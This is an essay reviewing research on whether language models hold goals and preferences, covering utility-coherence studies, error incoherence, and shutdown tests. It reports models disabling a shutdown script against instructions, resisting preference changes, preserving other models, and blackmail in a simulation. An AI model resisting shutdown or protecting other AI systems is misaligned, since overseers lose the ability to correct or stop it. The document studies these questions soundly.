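In another task, a model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. The environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The score compared how reliably a model built during this task with how reliably it built when it only had to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built equally reliably in both, although no model did the full task perfectly. GPT-4o scored lower because it was almost perfect at building alone but no better than the others in the full task. Having an ability and using it for a goal are therefore separate traits in these models.

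Everitt and colleagues ask whether models "slack off" and wonder whether they get impatient. These words suggest an explanation that the score can't confirm, because it is calculated only from the three averages. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once might be pursuing that objective very well. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved, though not to the level its abilities would allow.

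One of their tests comes closer to measuring persistence. The model builds a tower from 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Among the five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, those that scored higher on the main tasks were also more inclined to rebuild, but the three Gemini models did not fit the pattern. This is slight evidence that the two traits occur together, but not yet evidence of a persistent goal, because a model that rebuilds a tower during a task may give the tower no weight once the task is over.

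### Whether a test measures the same trait in people and in models

Everitt and colleagues took another measure from psychology. In a progressive ratio task, people have to do more and more work for each further reward, and psychologists use how long they continue to measure motivation. Estimating the height of a block is similar, because later measurements improve the estimate less than earlier ones. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, so taking twenty measurements, which would probably be a sign of diligence in a person, may mean that such a model is stuck in a loop. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not distinguish habitual from deliberate behavior.

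Statisticians call the property that is missing here measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if members with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait)

Nobody can observe the trait directly, so one needs a model of how answers depend on it. A common one is:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

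Here xᵢ is a respondent's answer to question i, and η (eta) is how much of the trait the respondent has. λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, τᵢ is the answer to expect when η is 0, and εᵢ is random error. The check then has three steps:

1. The same questions go with the same trait in both groups.
2. Each λᵢ is the same in both groups, so a given difference in the trait makes the same difference to the answers.
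3. Each τᵢ is also the same. Only then can one compare the average scores of the two groups.

At the second and third steps, researchers fit the model twice, first letting the numbers differ between the groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the model fits much worse when the numbers are equal, the test fails that step.

People who agree with one of the statements "I finish what I start" and "I often leave jobs half done" tend to disagree with the other. If language models tend to agree with whatever statement they read, they may agree with both. The first answer would make them look conscientious and the second careless. The questionnaire would then not measure conscientiousness in the models, because their two answers would not depend on a single trait the way people's answers do.

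The check also needs many respondents who differ from one another. A thousand answers from one language model show how much that model's answers vary, which is a bit like asking one person the same question on a thousand days.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's answers stay the same when only the form of a question changes. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. So whether a model's opinions appear closer to Japan's than to Brazil's could depend on which option came first.

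Their second questionnaire bears on whether traits go together in models as they do in people. It has 24 questions about six dimensions of national culture, such as long-term versus short-term orientation. Khan and colleagues had the models answer as people from 65 countries would, and then grouped the countries by their scores. Indulgence versus restraint contributed most to the grouping in the human data, while avoidance of uncertainty contributed most in the models' answers. So relationships between traits that hold for people may not hold for a language model, even when it is imitating people.

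### Stable preferences

These results make it doubtful that language models have stable preferences, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a lot of stability. They showed 23 models pairs of possible outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The models had to choose the one they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

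Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, which matters because some models favor whichever option comes first. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) describes a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, that always favored the first option in choices between products with different features and prices, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. A model that always answers "A" picks each option equally often when asked in both orders, so it is correctly scored as indifferent.

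They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the system chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 percent. Preferences are more coherent when one set of utilities more accurately predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

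Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, the estimated probability that preferences among three options formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for a system that chose at random. The preferences also predicted some free-text answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

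In some of the questions, GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums paid up to 60 months later. Its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a payment k months away is worth 1/(1 + rk) of its amount. With r = 0.1, a payment in five years is worth about 14 percent of its amount. If the discounting were exponential (g^k, as in the example with points) and had the same effect in the first month, the payment would be worth only about 0.3 percent.

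Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on future value. They also note that people tend to discount hyperbolically, so a language model that had learned how people choose between sums of money might give the same answers without giving any weight to what happens after its own task. The resemblance to humans is part of what makes the result interesting, but it also supports this explanation.

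They also examined whether models object to having their preferences changed, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer would. When asked about outcomes in which one of their preferences would later be reversed, larger models liked those outcomes less when the preference was stronger. Here a preference for keeping one's preferences does seem to accompany coherence. But the models only answered questions about imaginary futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show current models actively resisting such changes.

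They found that GPT-4o seemed to value people's lives differently depending on nationality, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with a different scale. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others when it had to favor one side, but it expressed no preference in every comparison when that answer was allowed.

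Many other models also choose a neutral answer when one is offered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers 24 models that could reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked about their preferences. They gave one of these replies between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues had tried many changes of wording themselves, such as translating the questions, introducing typing errors, relabeling the options and embedding the questions in software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed very little. This is compatible with Khan's result, because a forced choice shows which option someone tends to pick but not whether the difference matters to them. Someone who has to choose between a blue pen and a black one may take the blue one every time, in any language, without caring which they get.

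The neutral answer isn't necessarily the right one, because GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives count equally regardless of what it would do in other situations, as some people have. To find out whether a ranking matters to a system, researchers have to check whether it affects anything besides the system's answers to questions about its preferences.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

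*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. It first replicated the finding about coherence. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94 percent of its other choices.

They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each task was part of a competition in which, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving a number of people of some nationality from a terminal illness. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which could not see the promised outcome, judged which piece of work was better.

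A person who cared about the outcome might be expected to try harder for the one they preferred. The models did not do measurably better work for it. In other comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference:

| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
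| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so it is compatible with no effect. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay. Work for a preferred outcome was no better than work done under the ordinary prompt. Urging the models to do well clearly improved on the ordinary prompt, so they were not already doing their best.

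One objection is that the models did not believe in the sponsor. But the sponsor who promised to fund something harmful was just as imaginary, and those prompts made the work worse. This only partly answers the objection, because Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A model could have learned to respond badly to any mention of those outcomes without expecting any consequences.

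Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate behavior the way similar preferences might in living creatures. That comparison needs evidence about people doing the same tasks, since a professional translator may work equally carefully for a client they like and one they dislike. Giving human writers the same prompts would show how large an effect to expect from someone who cares about the outcome.

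Preferences can still affect behavior in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. If both studies are right, these models rank outcomes but don't reliably work harder for the ones they prefer, although in people preference is usually a fair guide to effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, so the two traits might still occur together in those.

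### Consistency in long tasks

Someone with a goal usually aims at much the same thing on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this is true of language models when they fail. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error due to variance.

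Suppose two systems are each meant to order 100 chairs. One always orders 90, and the other orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1. The first might be pursuing a wrong goal, such as spending less money, while the second is not consistently aiming at any wrong number.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because difficult questions take more reasoning, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent with one another, although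 about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as inconsistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

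This measure is easy to overinterpret because a system can become more reliable overall while its remaining errors look more random. If a system's squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and its variance falls from 40 to 20, its incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67 because the squared bias fell by a larger proportion.

The measure also needs a correct answer to compare with, and Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks specified the objective well. They warn that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the system improves, so that it does the wrong thing more consistently. The results are therefore evidence against expecting capable systems to consistently pursue a wrong goal that arose by accident, but much weaker evidence against expecting them to pursue one that came from a badly chosen training objective.

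Most of this evidence does not depend on any resemblance to people. The exception is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. This may partly reflect how much the participants knew about each one, since people can more easily name a politician's conflicting aims than a beetle's.

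In one example relevant to self-preservation, Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected and got a different answer nearly every time. Someone who read only one answer might have thought the model had a definite attitude to shutdown.

### Shutdown tests

Answers to questions are weak evidence about resistance to shutdown, so Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, tested behavior instead. According to Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of questions and told them partway through that the next request for a question would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Palisade Research reports that some leading models disabled the script, even when explicitly told not to.

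This is better evidence than Boudry's chess program, which cannot prevent anyone from unplugging it. These models could block the shutdown or let it happen, and their resistance can be counted without guessing what they wanted. But the count doesn't show why they resisted. A model might give weight to its own survival, to finishing the remaining questions, or to an instruction to answer all of them.

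In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in the same environment. They read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When they explicitly told the model that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished.

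A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its behavior, so the effect of changing the instructions is stronger evidence than the reasoning. It shows that whatever led Gemini 2.5 Pro to resist was weaker, in this setting, than its tendency to follow a clear instruction. The model may still have given some weight to staying in operation.

A member of the Palisade team has since agreed that something like a drive to complete the task, rather than a general wish to survive, explains much of the resistance, and says the team never claimed otherwise. Palisade says current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. The two groups largely agree about the cause and differ more over how worrying it is.

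Stuart Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch in order to finish its task, so the same motive in a real system is worrying enough for the shutdown argument. If the models in Palisade's experiment resisted shutdown to finish their task, the experiment is a real but mild case of the same behavior. DeepMind's result shows that a clear instruction can outweigh the task, but this helps only if whoever writes the instructions foresees the conflict.

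The experiment is weaker evidence of a goal that extends beyond the task. The shutdown came while questions remained unanswered, so resisting it would also have served a goal limited to answering them.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that such results might support: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will too unless developers take substantial steps to prevent it, and that future systems will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. He thinks the results suggest that the first claim may already be true, but notes that the results for twelve of the models could well count against widespread resistance. The third claim needs much more support, since a system that ignores an ambiguous instruction about a quiz might still obey a clear one when lives are at stake.

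### Lessons from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They identify three faults in the ape research: the researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend that researchers who study scheming avoid these faults.

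The best-known ape in that research was Nim Chimpsky. Herbert Terrace, who led the project, at first thought Nim was forming sentences in sign language. When he and his colleagues studied video recordings, they found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made, so the teachers' behavior partly explained his signing. DeepMind's change to the instructions similarly tested whether the experimenters' own words explained the resistance.

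The criticism applies more to some research on goals than to other research. Everitt and colleagues and Hägele and colleagues define what they measure and use many trials, so they do not rely on anecdotes. A single transcript of a model sabotaging a script is an anecdote. It can refute the claim that no model ever does this, but it cannot show how often models do it or why.

To meet the criticism, a researcher has to say in advance which observations would count against the humanlike explanation, not just avoid words like "wants." If resistance counts as evidence of a survival drive, and compliance counts as evidence that the system is hiding one, no result could count against the explanation. This problem is hard to avoid completely, because a system with a harmful goal might have a reason to behave well during a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in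 Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point, arguing that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable. Evidence from inside the system could help, but the researcher would again have to say beforehand what a survival drive would look like there.

### Traits learned from human text

Fortune (2026) reports on a study by University of California researchers in which AI models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers interpreted this in explicitly humanlike terms, suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like solidarity among AIs. They also suggested that the models may have picked up patterns from human data, where people protect their families and even strangers.

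The argument for solidarity is a weak analogy if it rests only on the fact that people who protect one another often feel solidarity. The suggestion about human data is better because it offers a possible cause of the resemblance. Researchers could test it by training two models that differ only in whether their data include stories of people protecting others, then comparing how the models behave.

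In 2026, researchers at Anthropic developed a more general hypothesis of this kind, the persona selection model. On this view, a language model first learns from human text to imitate many different characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that people talk to. The assistant may have humanlike traits because the characters in the text had them.

This affects the strength of the analogy between people and AI systems. Zador and LeCun objected that machines did not go through the natural selection that made people resist death. But if human behavior shaped the text and the text shaped the model, the model could have acquired that resistance without natural selection. In Mary Hesse's terms, natural selection would not be essential to how the trait arises in the machine, even if it was essential in humans.

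The hypothesis also gives a reason to expect traits to occur together. Characters in stories who plan for years towards some end usually still care about it after an interruption, so a model that learned to imitate their planning might also learn their persistence. Hyperbolic discounting fits this idea, and so does the finding that models produced better work when told they were world-class. The finding that models don't work harder for outcomes they prefer fits less well, unless the assistant resembles a professional who works equally hard for every client.

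But the text also includes stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and Boudry attributes the blackmail in Anthropic's simulation to these stories. A model that behaved like HAL 9000 would have learned from human writing without resembling most of the people who wrote it. So even if the hypothesis is true, we have to ask which character a model is imitating before we draw conclusions about it from how people behave.

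The hypothesis gives no support to the analogy for systems that did not learn from human text. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in gridworlds had no human characters to imitate. If such an agent prevents its own shutdown, the explanation has to come from its rewards, its training and what it can do in its environment.
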